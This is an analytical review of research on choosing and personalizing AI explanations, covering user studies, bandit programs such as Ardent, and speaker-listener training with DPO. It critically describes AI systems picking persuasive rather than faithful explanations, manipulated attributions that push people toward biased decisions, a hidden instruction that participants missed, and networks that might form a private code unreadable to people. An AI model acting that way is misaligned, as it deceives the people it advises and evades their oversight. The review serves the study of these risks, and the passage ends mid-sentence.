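Participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid. At each junction the car stopped, and a program suggested a direction and explained why. A small street map showed the car and its destination but not the roadblocks, so participants needed the suggestions to find the fastest route. After choosing a direction, they answered yes or no when asked if they wanted more explanations in that format.

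About 30% of the suggestions were wrong and pointed the opposite way from the fastest route. The explanation for a wrong suggestion always cited something irrelevant, such as the weather or the car radio. The researchers told participants about this rule and advised them to do the opposite of any such suggestion.

| Format | What the participant saw | Sign of a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A sentence giving a reason for the suggestion | The reason is irrelevant, such as clear skies |
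| Feature-importance map | The view from the car with parts highlighted, including the suggested direction in green | The sky is highlighted |
| Decision tree | A flowchart of true-or-false checks with one path highlighted | The path includes an irrelevant check, such as rush-hour traffic |

The importance maps resemble feature attributions for images, but the researchers made them by hand, as they did all the other explanations. The program found the fastest route with a standard search algorithm and then reversed some of the answers, without considering the weather or the radio. The explanations for wrong suggestions were therefore false accounts of how the program worked.

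Participants could make better decisions without learning anything about the program, as in the system Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, where highlighted punctuation signals that a prediction is wrong. The experiments can therefore show which formats help people catch errors, but not which are faithful.

The main measure of performance was inappropriate compliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Lai and colleagues measured over-reliance in the same way. Here the measure reflected more than understanding, as some participants recognized a suggestion as wrong but still followed it because it pointed towards the destination and they hoped the road would be clear.

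### Preferred formats and useful formats

In the first study, 30 participants with an average age of 24 completed nine routes, three with each format. Most participants in this research were university students. Participants in the first study ranked language above importance maps and importance maps above decision trees (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also accepted fewer wrong suggestions with language than with importance maps (p = 0.002), but Silva and colleagues report no such advantage over decision trees. Decision trees took the longest to read, but participants were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with them.

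Language explanations may have done well partly because they were easy to memorize. There were only six, and a few participants said memorizing the correct ones was easier than applying the rule. The team later increased the number to 47 and made the other formats more complex. A pilot of these changes with 12 people found no significantly different trends, but such a small pilot could easily miss one. An irrelevant word may also be easier to notice than a highlighted patch of sky. The formats might compare differently with real attributions, where no agreed sign marks a wrong prediction.

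A participant's favourite format did not predict which one they performed best with. For example, those who preferred importance maps did not perform best with them. But most participants preferred language, so there were few people in whom to detect a link between preferring another format and performing well with it.

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) reported early results from 17 participants in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*. Some participants performed worst with their preferred format. More than a quarter performed at least as well with another format as they did with language, and the team concluded that personalization was crucial.

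Chance could explain much of this variation. Suppose everyone accepts 20% of wrong suggestions with language and 30% with importance maps, and sees ten wrong suggestions in each format. About 40% of people would then do at least as well with importance maps, even though language is better for everyone. To show that people really differ, a study would have to test them twice and find that the same people do better with the same format both times.

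Tambwekar's (2024) dissertation, *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions*, provides stronger evidence that people can prefer a less useful format. In one study, 231 people read an explanation of how a simulated car drove on a highway and then predicted its next actions. They rated text as easier to use than a decision tree (p < 0.05), but predicted the car's actions better with the tree (p < 0.001). Unlike in the city study, the explanations described the rules the car actually followed, and every format contained the same information.

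Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, raise the alternative of teaching people to use the more useful explanation. They expect users to prefer an explanation adapted to them, but preference is a poor basis for choosing between adapting and teaching if users prefer the format that helps them less.

### Mixing approval with performance

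For the second study, Silva and colleagues built a program that chose a format at each junction. It keeps a tally for each format of n interactions, of which n₊ were positive and n₋ negative, and calculates

v = −(n₋ · n / n₊) / K

where K is the number of formats with at least one negative interaction. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each format's eᵛ by the sum of eᵛ over all three formats. Formats with many negative interactions therefore appear less often.

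The program does this twice. For approval, a positive interaction is a "yes" to seeing the format again. For performance, it is a correct turn. The program then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

P(format) = λ · P_approval(format) + (1 − λ) · P_performance(format)

The weight λ depends on the risk of a mistake. A neural network predicts which direction the participant will choose from information such as the car's position and the destination. It adjusts to each participant over time. λ equals the probability of the most likely choice if that choice is the correct turn, and one minus that probability if it is wrong. The program is meant to follow the participant's preferences when a mistake is unlikely and otherwise to show the formats that have worked best for them.

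The table uses invented counts for a participant who has seen each format ten times.

| Format | Yes / no answers | Correct / wrong turns | Approval only | Performance only | Mixed, λ = 0.9 | Mixed, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 / 2 | 9 / 1 | 37% | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Importance map | 9 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 59% | 9% | 54% | 19% |
| Decision tree | 5 / 5 | 8 / 2 | 3% | 35% | 6% | 29% |

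This participant likes importance maps but makes the most mistakes with them. The importance map scores −(1 × 10 / 9) / 3 ≈ −0.37 for approval and −(4 × 10 / 6) / 3 ≈ −2.22 for performance. If the network assigns a 90% probability to the participant turning the right way, λ is 0.9 and the program shows an importance map 54% of the time. If it assigns an 80% probability to a particular wrong turn, λ is 0.2 and the program shows the map 19% of the time.

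The formulas sometimes favor a format that the participant approved of at a lower rate. The score depends on the number of negative interactions and not just their share, so a format can score worse because it appeared more often. For example, a format with 18 "yes" and 2 "no" answers (90% approval) scores worse than one with 4 "yes" and 1 "no" (80%).

The rule for λ also fails when the network is unsure. If it gives the correct turn a probability of 40% and the other two directions 30% each, λ is 0.4. If it gives one of the wrong turns 40% and the correct turn 30%, λ rises to 0.6. Approval then counts for more, although a mistake has become more likely. Setting λ to the probability of the correct turn would avoid this.

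A bigger practical obstacle is that the program needs the correct turn both to count mistakes and to set λ. A lender can count past mistakes once it learns which borrowers repaid, but setting λ requires the correct answer before the user decides. A system that had that answer could give it to the user. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers may be hard to obtain outside a simulator, and suggest getting them from satellite navigation for driving.

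### Results of the personalization study

The second study had 60 participants. Each completed a practice route and two calibration routes, in which the program collected its first counts. They then completed three routes with the balanced method and three with one alternative, in an order that varied between participants. The table compares each alternative with the balanced method. Differences reported with only a p-value were not significant.

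| Alternative | Participants | "Yes" answers during the task | Preference afterwards | Wrong suggestions accepted | Steps beyond the fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 12 | More (p = 0.02) | p = 0.12 | More (p = 0.02) | More (p = 0.04) |
| Performance only | 24 | p = 0.11 | p = 0.96 | p = 0.15 | p = 0.31 |
| Random formats | 12 | p = 0.32 | Lower (p = 0.04) | More (p = 0.03) | p = 0.15 |
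| Language only | 12 | p = 0.21 | p = 0.83 | p = 0.87 | p = 0.38 |

When the program chose explanations based only on user approval, participants gave more positive feedback but accepted more wrong suggestions and took longer routes. This is direct evidence that explanations chosen to please users can lead them to worse decisions.

However, the evidence is not strong. The team ran 20 tests, including tests of decision times, which didn't differ significantly. If the methods were all equally good, about one test would be significant by chance. Five were significant, so some of the differences are probably real. But the strictest common correction for 20 tests requires a p-value below 0.0025, and none of the five p-values is close to that.

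Silva and colleagues also report that participants later thought the balanced method had accommodated their preferences better than the approval-only method. That difference was not significant, and the team estimates that this comparison alone would need more than 60 participants.

The balanced method did no better than the performance-only method on any measure, even with twice as many participants as in the other comparisons. The study therefore supports considering performance but shows no benefit from adding approval. Silva and colleagues suggest that participants cared more about reaching the destination than about the format. Participants didn't feel that the performance-only program ignored their preferences, even when it kept showing formats they had rejected. This makes sense in a task where people soon see whether they took a wrong turn. A loan officer may not learn for years whether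 a decision was right, and may mind an unwelcome format more.

### Individual choice or one good format

The balanced method's advantage over random selection doesn't show that people need different formats. Random selection shows importance maps a third of the time, and participants in the first study accepted more wrong suggestions with these maps than with language. A program that learned to avoid importance maps could beat random selection even if language were best for everyone.

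The balanced method showed no significant advantage over giving everyone language explanations, which is a fairer comparison. The study does not support two conclusions that Silva and colleagues draw: that balanced personalization will do no worse than the best format in a new setting, and that it avoids the need for a study to find that format. With only 12 participants, even if nine had done better with language and three with the balanced method, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.15 on a simple sign test). The team also trained the network that sets λ partly on data from the first study, so the method has not yet worked without such a study.

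Researchers could test individual fit directly by giving some participants the formats that the program had chosen for someone else. If these participants did as well as those who received their own formats, the program would have learned which formats are good in general, not which suit each person.

Another way to personalize explanations is to ask users about traits such as age and personality. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such traits matter for feature attributions. 149 people reviewed a classifier's judgments about which online comments were toxic, with LIME's ten most important words highlighted in each comment. They then took a 15-point test on how the system worked.

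Gender, experience with AI and four of the five personality traits had no significant relationship with test scores. Scores were about one point lower for every 18 years of age, and participants who rated themselves as more open to new experiences also scored lower. Age and the five personality traits together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that their short questionnaire measured openness poorly, and conclude that lay users may be more alike than different.

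However, everyone in this study saw the same kind of explanation. The results show that these traits are weak predictors of how well someone understands LIME highlights, but they don't show whether some people would do better with another kind of explanation. Older participants might have needed a different kind, or they might have scored lower whichever kind they saw.

The study also found almost no correlation (0.01) between participants' ratings of their own understanding and their test scores, which is a reason to distrust approval. A system that chose explanations by those ratings would have learned almost nothing about how well users did on the test.

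Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) had more success with traits in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They worked with a tutoring program that gives students hints and can explain why it chose each one. Earlier research had found that less conscientious students learned more when these explanations were available, while more conscientious students learned less. Students who disliked demanding mental work tended to ignore the explanations.

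Bahel and colleagues recruited students who scored low on both conscientiousness and enjoyment of mental effort. For 20 of them, the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they tried to close it too soon. The other 16 had to click to see an explanation. Students in the automatic group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. They also achieved 70% of the possible improvement from pre-test to post-test, compared with 20% in the other group (p < 0.001). The personalization changed only the timing of the explanations, so it could not make their content less faithful.

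This is a very large effect for such a simple change. But only students with these traits took part, so the result doesn't show whether explanations should open automatically just for them or for everyone. The main reason not to open them for everyone is the earlier finding that conscientious students learned less with explanations.

Other tests of adaptive explanations also leave the question open. In *Let people fail!* (2024), participants who received adaptive explanations took more actions during training than those who received standard ones (p = 0.04), but did no better in the assessment afterwards. In an experiment with the board game Risk in Tambwekar's dissertation, a program either chose explanations based on players' past performance or let the players choose. Both approaches improved players' strategy compared with the alternatives, but the result missed the usual 0.05 threshold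 for significance (p < 0.07). One alternative was a fixed explanation, but it was a complete diagram of the AI's decision process, not the best of the four explanations available to the other groups.

Personalization would therefore have to justify the effort it requires. Nimmo and colleagues point out that filling in a questionnaire is worthwhile only if someone will use a system repeatedly, and that few explanation systems for lay users are used that way. Even when designers have the answers, they don't know what kind of explanation would help an older user. The driving program needed feedback at every junction and two calibration routes before it began to personalize, and still showed no advantage over language.

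Nimmo and colleagues recommend focusing on larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. In one study that Bahel and colleagues cite, patients preferred less detailed explanations of a system for managing speech impairments, while their clinicians preferred more detail. Giving each group its own version would avoid profiling individuals. But these are also preferences, so a designer would still need to test which version helps each group.

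## Choosing explanations by their effect on decisions

Silva and colleagues' driving program learned partly from what participants said about each format. Other programs learn only from what a person decides after seeing an explanation. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes one called Ardent, built for experts who make high-stakes decisions with a model's advice. Earlier programs had learned from how much users said they trusted an explanation, or how well they could predict the model's output. Chan and colleagues argue that an explanation can do well on these measures without improving decisions.

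Learning from decisions is a contextual bandit problem. A learner repeatedly observes a situation, called the context, picks one option and receives a reward for that option only. It therefore has to divide its choices between options that have done well and options it has rarely tried. Here the options are explanations, and the designer decides what counts as a reward.

In *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (Behrens, Teso and Mottin, 2021), the reward was the user's rating of a prediction together with its explanation. These ratings trained the model that made the predictions, so the model changed when a user disliked an explanation. Ardent chooses among post-hoc explanations of a model without changing the model.

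### How Ardent learns what convinces an expert

The expert first states what they intend to do, and the model then gives its recommendation. If the two differ, Ardent shows explanations of the recommendation one at a time until the expert makes a final decision.

Ardent assumes that the expert has a degree of belief in each possible action and revises it after every explanation. If b(a) is the belief that action a is right, then after explanation e

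new b(a) ∝ b(a) · q(e, x, a)

where x is the case, and "∝" means that the beliefs are rescaled to add up to 1. The number q is the explanation's propensity, which reflects how likely the expert thinks they would be to see this explanation if a were right. (The paper's formula also multiplies by the explanation's position in the sequence, but that number is the same for every action and cancels out.) The expert then picks each action with a probability equal to their belief in it.

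Ardent can't observe q, so it has to infer it from the final decisions. Suppose a doctor believes there is a 20% chance that a patient needs treatment, and the model recommends treatment. Ardent can show the doctor either a feature attribution or a similar past patient. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses about this doctor. The attribution has a propensity of 10 for treatment under hypothesis A, and the similar patient has that propensity under hypothesis B. All other propensities are 1.

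If the doctor sees only the attribution, the doctor treats the patient with probability (0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 71% under hypothesis A, but still 20% under hypothesis B. If the doctor then treats the patient, the probability of hypothesis A rises from 50% to 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.20) ≈ 78%. The table gives the results for each explanation and for both together.

| Explanations seen | Chance of treatment under A | Chance of treatment under B | Probability of A if the doctor treats | Probability of A if the doctor does not |
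|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 71% | 20% | 78% | 26% |
| Similar patient | 20% | 71% | 22% | 74% |
| Both | 71% | 71% | 50% | 50% |

When the doctor sees both explanations, Ardent learns nothing about which one was convincing. The doctor's request for a second explanation suggests that the first wasn't enough, but the update doesn't use this information.

The real program tracks many hypotheses, called particles, each a complete list of propensities. After a decision, it gives more weight to the particles under which that decision was likely and draws a new set according to those weights. It then shifts the new particles slightly at random so they don't become copies of each other. In one simulation, it needed about 1,000 particles to beat random explanations reliably.

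For the next case, Ardent picks one particle at random according to its weight and shows the explanations in order of their propensity for the recommended action under that particle. Ardent tries many orders early on, when the particles differ widely, and fewer later, when they are mostly similar.

This ranking is flawed because it would put an explanation with a propensity of 10 for both treatment and no treatment ahead of one with propensities of 5 and 1, even though only the second explanation would change the doctor's belief.

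### Simulated clinicians and human volunteers

Chan and colleagues first tested Ardent on simulated clinicians and two types of patient. For the first type, who never needed treatment, the clinicians were right 90% of the time and the model did no better than chance. These accuracies were reversed for the second type, who always needed treatment. Only one of the two explanations could persuade a clinician, and only to treat a patient of the second type.

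For these patients, accuracy started at 75%, the same as with random explanations, and rose to 95%. That is the share of cases in which the clinician or the model is right, since both are wrong in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. But the simulation couldn't show what happens when the most convincing explanation supports bad advice, because no explanation in it could persuade a clinician to do the wrong thing.

In the second experiment, 32 volunteers from the researchers' institution sorted 70 small, blurry photographs into ten categories, such as frog and truck. The researchers favoured images that people and neural networks often misclassify, and the model classified only half of them correctly. Two of the five explanation methods were feature attributions (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT), two showed similar images, and one looked for the smallest patch that would change the prediction if covered.

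| Condition | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| Participants' first answers | 72.5% ± 6.2 |
| Only the method the participant had named as their favourite | 75.7% ± 4.0 |
| Explanations in random order | 76.1% ± 3.8 |
| Explanations ordered by Ardent | 83.4% ± 5.0 |

Participants in the Ardent group also looked at 31.4% fewer explanations than those in the random-order group. Chan and colleagues conclude that Ardent may identify people's preferences better than people can themselves.

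The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports significant differences (p < 0.01), but each group had only about 11 people. The confidence intervals for Ardent and random order overlap slightly, and if they describe variation between participants, they imply a p-value nearer 0.02. The figure for first answers combines all three groups, so it doesn't show whether the Ardent group was already better at the task. The favourite-method group also saw only one explanation per image, while the others could click through five.

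The Ardent group's accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points from their first answers, or eight images out of 70. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so participants may have corrected eight mistakes, or corrected 15 and made seven new ones by following the model.

### Combinations of explanations for quiz players

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, rewarded their program for correct decisions instead of agreement. Their participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, with clues that go from obscure to obvious. A player can interrupt at any point but gets only one attempt. The program always showed a BERT-based model's current best guess, and could add any of these:

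- the model's top five guesses with its confidence in each
- four similar questions from the training data
- highlights on the most important words in the question, which are a feature attribution
- highlights on the same words in the similar questions
- an "Autopilot" signal that recommends answering when the model's first guess is far enough ahead of its second

Excluding combinations that make no sense, such as highlights on similar questions that aren't displayed, leaves 20 combinations. A correct answer earned more the earlier it came, with 0.3 points for one halfway through the question and 0.05 for one at the end. These rewards were based on the chance of beating an opponent in past games.

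The program chose a combination for each question with LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that predicts the reward of each option and adds a bonus for uncertainty. It based its predictions on the question, the model's confidence, the player's record so far and the share of words highlighted. Suppose one combination had a predicted reward of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.02, while a rarely tried one had 0.15 and 0.10. The program would pick the second because its total was higher (0.25 against 0.22), and the result would make later predictions for that combination less uncertain.

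Twenty crowdworkers each answered 60 questions on their own, and 20 Quizbowl enthusiasts competed against each other on 144 new questions. The baselines were all the explanations at once, random combinations, the Autopilot signal alone and, for crowdworkers only, no explanations. Feng and Boyd-Graber also let the Autopilot play without a human.

In both groups, players did best with the combinations that the program selected. With these, the enthusiasts also beat the Autopilot playing alone, and their lead over players who saw all the explanations grew during the game. The crowdworkers only matched the Autopilot and did slightly better than with all the explanations. The study averaged four crowdworkers per condition and reported no significance tests, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

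After about 60 questions, the program ranked question highlights above similar questions, and similar questions above lists of alternative guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber had found the same order in an earlier study. As in the driving study, the program may have learned only what works for most people. The experiment could have tested this by giving one group a single set of explanations based on that general order, but it did not.

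*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did include a general baseline, which combined what its program, Modiste, had learned from ten earlier participants. Modiste also learns from correct answers, but it chooses between forms of support, such as a model's prediction or other people's answers, rather than between explanations.

Personalization with Modiste helped only where the best form of support varied. On images altered so that different animals called for different support, one version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than the baseline, though with only five people per condition. On exam questions, it did no better than always showing a language model's answer, which helped most participants.

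### Agreement and correctness as rewards

Ardent's stated objective is to maximize how often the expert takes the recommended action. The table compares this reward with correct decisions for two invented explanations, where the expert faces a yes-or-no decision and initially disagrees with the advice.

| | Persuasive explanation | Revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts right advice | 90% | 80% |
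| Expert accepts wrong advice | 80% | 20% |
| Agreement, if half the advice is right | 85% | 50% |
| Correct decisions, if half the advice is right | 55% | 80% |
| Agreement, if 95% of the advice is right | 89.5% | 77% |
| Correct decisions, if 95% of the advice is right | 86.5% | 80% |

When half the advice is wrong, a program that rewards agreement selects the persuasive explanation, while one that rewards correct decisions selects the explanation that reveals errors. When 95% of the advice is right, both programs select the persuasive explanation, even though it leads the expert to accept four times as much wrong advice as the other explanation does. To discourage this, a designer would have to penalize accepting wrong advice more heavily than rejecting good advice.

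*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, using AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but rejection of wrong advice did not improve (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). Decisions became more accurate only because people agreed more often with advice that was usually right. A program that rewarded correct decisions would still have rewarded these explanations.

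Rewarding correctness also requires knowing the right answer soon after the decision. Quiz questions have known answers, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that Modiste relies on immediate feedback. Lenders find out late whether a borrower repaid, and never find out whether a rejected applicant would have. Agreement can be measured immediately in any setting. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries rewarding how much the person learns about the task.

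Rewarding correct decisions doesn't make explanations faithful either. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a neural network to predict how people respond to advice and feature attributions, then searched for the attribution scores most likely to produce a chosen decision. The search started from random scores and required only that their total support the model's recommendation, so the scores could completely misrepresent how the model worked.

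When Li and Yin aimed for accurate decisions, people did better with these scores than with LIME or SHAP in three of four tasks. Scores aimed at biased decisions made people less fair, for instance towards women when judging who earned a high income. In both cases, participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the real ones.

### The expert as a safeguard

Chan and colleagues consider Ardent safe because a human always makes the final decision. They compare the process to a debate in which the expert is also the judge. To limit manipulation, they allow only explanation methods that offer some insight into the model. If the model is wrong, they expect the explanations to expose its nonsensical reasoning and lead the expert to ignore the model. They also criticize recommender systems designed to make people follow the model's recommendation.

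Ardent's objective is open to the same criticism. The program has no information about whether the advice is right, and it favours the most persuasive explanation either way. Suppose the model mistakes a cat for a frog because of a green background. A faithful attribution highlights the background and exposes the mistake, while a less faithful one highlights the animal and looks reasonable. If experts reject the advice after seeing the faithful attribution and accept it after seeing the less faithful one, Ardent will learn to show the less faithful one first.

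Using only established methods rules out invented scores like Li and Yin's, but established methods can still differ in faithfulness. Chan and colleagues report no test of how faithfully their five methods described the network. This safeguard would be stronger if every method had passed such a test before Ardent ranked it.

Even a faithful explanation protects an expert only if they notice what is wrong with it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) followed the same sequence as Ardent. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, showed them AI advice, and let them change their answers. Most participants also saw feature attributions. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 48% of the time if the advice was right and 34% if it was wrong. They had some ability to recognize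 bad advice, but they still often followed it.

The format of the explanation also affected how persuasive it was, and text was the most persuasive format for participants with no experience of AI. Of those who read the attributions as text, 77% switched to the advice when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, so text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. A program rewarded for agreement would still learn to give them text.

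Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants tested missed it. This is weaker evidence against Ardent, because the advice there matched everyone's first answer. Participants spent about twice as long on advice that contradicted them, and Ardent is used only after a disagreement. But if the expert and the model make the same mistake, Ardent gives the expert no reason to reconsider. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes at least one of the two is right.

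*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an experiment in which people checked claims. Some participants reported that reading the explanations helped them spot faulty logic, but over-reliance did not differ significantly between those who saw explanations and those who did not.

Specialists may notice more than the paid online participants in these studies. Ardent's volunteers did well even though half of the model's answers were wrong, but they could look at the photograph again to see whether it showed a frog. A loan officer can't check in the same way whether an applicant will repay, so they have less to rely on when an explanation is convincing but wrong.

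## Training an explainer for listeners with different preferences

Ardent learns which existing explanations lead people to accept a model's advice. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, instead trained a program to write explanations from which someone could work out what the model predicted. The training is a guessing game between two neural networks. One network, the speaker, receives the internal features that an image classifier has computed from a picture and produces a few claims, such as "black wing: yes" or "striped wing: no". The other, the listener, has to guess the classifier's prediction from the claims alone.

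The classifier never changes. The explanations are lists of claims instead of feature scores, but choosing six of 312 claims is much like choosing which words of an attribution to highlight.

### The rational speech act model

The game is based on the rational speech act model, a theory of how people understand more than the literal meaning of words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, illustrate it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of these objects in mind and can say one word to identify it. The model has three steps:

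literal listener: P_L0(w | u) ∝ [1 if u is true of w, otherwise 0] · P(w)

speaker: P_S(u | w) ∝ P_L0(w | u) · P(u)

pragmatic listener: P_L1(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) · P(w)

w is the object and u is the word. P(w) is how likely each object is beforehand, and P(u) is how much the speaker favours each word in general. The table shows what happens with the word "blue" if all objects start out equally likely and all words equally favoured.

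| Object | Literal listener's belief after "blue" | Chance that the speaker says "blue" for this object | Pragmatic listener's belief after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Blue circle | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Green square | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", because that word identifies it with certainty. Since the speaker didn't say it, the pragmatic listener infers that the square is more likely.

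Feng and Tan (2022), in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, had already proposed applying this model to explanations of AI. They pointed out that LIME's usual display relies on everyone being able to distinguish its colours and reading them the same way. They also warned that a program can only approximate how a human listener sees the world, and that the error is hard to measure.

### Scoring a list of claims

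In the classifier game, w is the classifier's prediction ŷ and u is a list of claims about the image x. Teneggi and colleagues rank lists by

score = fidelity(u, x) + α · P_L(ŷ | u)

fidelity(u, x) = (true "yes" claims + γ · true "no" claims) / all claims in the list

where P_L(ŷ | u) is the probability that the listener gives to the classifier's prediction after reading the list. The team set α to 0.2 and γ to 0.4. "No" claims count for less because they are too easy to get right: a typical bird in the data has only about 30 of the 312 traits in the vocabulary. To decide which claims are true, the program uses human annotations for birds and another AI model's answers for everyday photographs.

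Suppose the classifier predicts "American goldfinch" and the speaker has produced two lists. The listener's probabilities are invented.

| List of six claims | Fidelity | Listener's probability for "goldfinch" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six true "yes" claims that fit many birds | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| B: five true "yes" claims and one true "no" claim that fit few other birds | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

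List B wins because it helps the listener more. With α = 0, the listener would be ignored and list A would win. The team calls a speaker literal if it is trained with α = 0 and pragmatic if it is trained with a positive α.

The score discourages false claims without ruling them out. If the speaker replaced the "no" claim in B with a false "yes" claim that raised the listener's probability to 0.95, fidelity would fall to 0.83. The total would be 0.83 + 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 1.02, still higher than the total for A, whose claims are all true.

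### Direct preference optimization

AlignXAI uses preferences to rank finished explanations, while Teneggi and colleagues use them to train the program that writes the explanations, with direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed DPO to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

The standard approach at the time had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward function r to the choices, and then used reinforcement learning to maximize the average reward minus β times the model's divergence from a reference model. The second term keeps the model from changing too much. In the notation of the guessing game, the best possible speaker for this goal is

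S*(u | x) = S_ref(u | x) · exp(r(u, x) / β) / Z(x)

where S_ref is the reference speaker and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(u, x) = β · log [S*(u | x) / S_ref(u | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is expensive to estimate because it is a sum over every possible list. But it is the same for both lists in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. DPO can therefore skip the reward function and adjust the speaker S directly to minimize

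−log σ( β · log [S(u⁺) / S_ref(u⁺)] − β · log [S(u⁻) / S_ref(u⁻)] )

where u⁺ is the preferred list and u⁻ the rejected one. For example, suppose the reference speaker produces each list with a probability of 10%. Before any training the formula inside σ is 0, so the speaker implies a 50% chance of the observed choice. If training raises the probability of u⁺ to 20% and lowers that of u⁻ to 5%, the implied chance with β = 0.6 is σ(0.83) ≈ 70%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.36.

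### Training the speaker and the listener in turn

Both networks start out random, so the speaker's lists are meaningless and the listener can't interpret them. Training then repeats two steps:

- **Speaker:** It produces four lists for each image. The program scores them, forms all six possible pairs, and updates the speaker by DPO. The speaker from the previous round serves as the reference.
- **Listener:** The new speaker produces eight lists for each image, and the listener practises guessing the classifier's prediction from them.

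Teneggi and colleagues stress that this procedure needs only pairwise preferences, which is useful when nobody has a model of the listener. They repeat the point in *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a shorter paper only on X-rays. But all the preferences in training came from the scoring formula, which uses the listener network's own probabilities. Each training round used six pairs for each of 9,430 bird images, or 56,580 comparisons, far more than people could supply. A version trained on human choices would have to learn from much less data, and the team has not tested one.

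### How often the listener recovered the prediction

The team tested the method on images of birds (the CUB data set), everyday photographs (300 ImageNet classes) and chest X-rays (CheXpert), where the classifier predicts whether an X-ray shows lung opacity.

| | CUB | ImageNet | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible predictions | 200 | 300 | 2 |
| Claims per explanation | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Classifier's accuracy | 75.70% | 82.11% | 78.21% |
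| Listener's accuracy, literal speaker | 13.49% | 33.72% | 84.62% |
| Listener's accuracy, V-IP | 26.17% | 51.05% | Not tested |
| Listener's accuracy, pragmatic speaker | 52.76% | 67.10% | 98.72% |

The improvement over the literal speaker is large but expected, since only the pragmatic speaker's training rewarded it for helping the listener. V-IP, from *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is a more demanding comparison. It classifies images by asking one question at a time, such as what colour a bird's head is. At each step it picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the label, given the answers so far. The answers completely explain V-IP's prediction, because it depends on nothing else. Teneggi and colleagues trained V-IP to reproduce their classifier's predictions instead of the true labels.

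V-IP does better when explanations are long. On ImageNet, it overtakes the pragmatic speaker beyond 40 claims. On CUB, the paper gives the crossover as 6 claims in one place and 12 in another. Teneggi and colleagues suspect that V-IP does badly with few claims because it chooses questions greedily, and the best first question may not belong to the best set of six. This matters less with more questions, and V-IP has the advantage of training its questioner and classifier together. However, it needs a separate program to answer its questions, and the team had none for X-rays.

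The nearly perfect X-ray result deserves some suspicion. The test set had 234 scans, so the percentages imply that the classifier misclassified 51 of them and that the listener failed to recover its prediction for only 3. The speaker must therefore have used claims about the scans to communicate at least 48 wrong predictions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) uses the same speaker-listener model but judges an explanation by how much it helps with the listener's later decisions. By that standard, clearly communicating a wrong diagnosis could count against an explanation.

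False claims may have contributed. On X-rays, the pragmatic speaker made less accurate claims than the literal speaker, which Teneggi and colleagues see as a sign of a trade-off between fidelity and helping the listener. On CUB, the two speakers' accuracy differed little.

The networks may also have developed a private code. For example, the speaker could mention "fracture: no" whenever the classifier predicts opacity and "pneumothorax: no" whenever it doesn't. Both claims are true of most scans, so fidelity is the same, and the listener can learn the code perfectly. A person reading the same claims would learn nothing about the prediction. The paper doesn't report such a code, but the score doesn't prevent one.

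The bird explanations do show a milder form of agreement between the networks. Lists for birds of the same species were more alike than the annotations of those birds, and the "no" claims were almost the same every time. Teneggi and colleagues suggest that the speaker may cooperate with the listener by finding a constant explanation for each label. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), which also used birds, distinguishes an explanation from a definition, which describes a class but not necessarily the particular image. A list that hardly varies within a species is close to a definition. The listener can learn from it which species the classifier predicted, but little about why it made that prediction for a particular photograph.

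### Simulated doctors and patients

To model different preferences, the team sorted the claims into groups and gave each simulated listener a preferred mix of groups, π. If an explanation's actual mix is g(u), the listener's probabilities are

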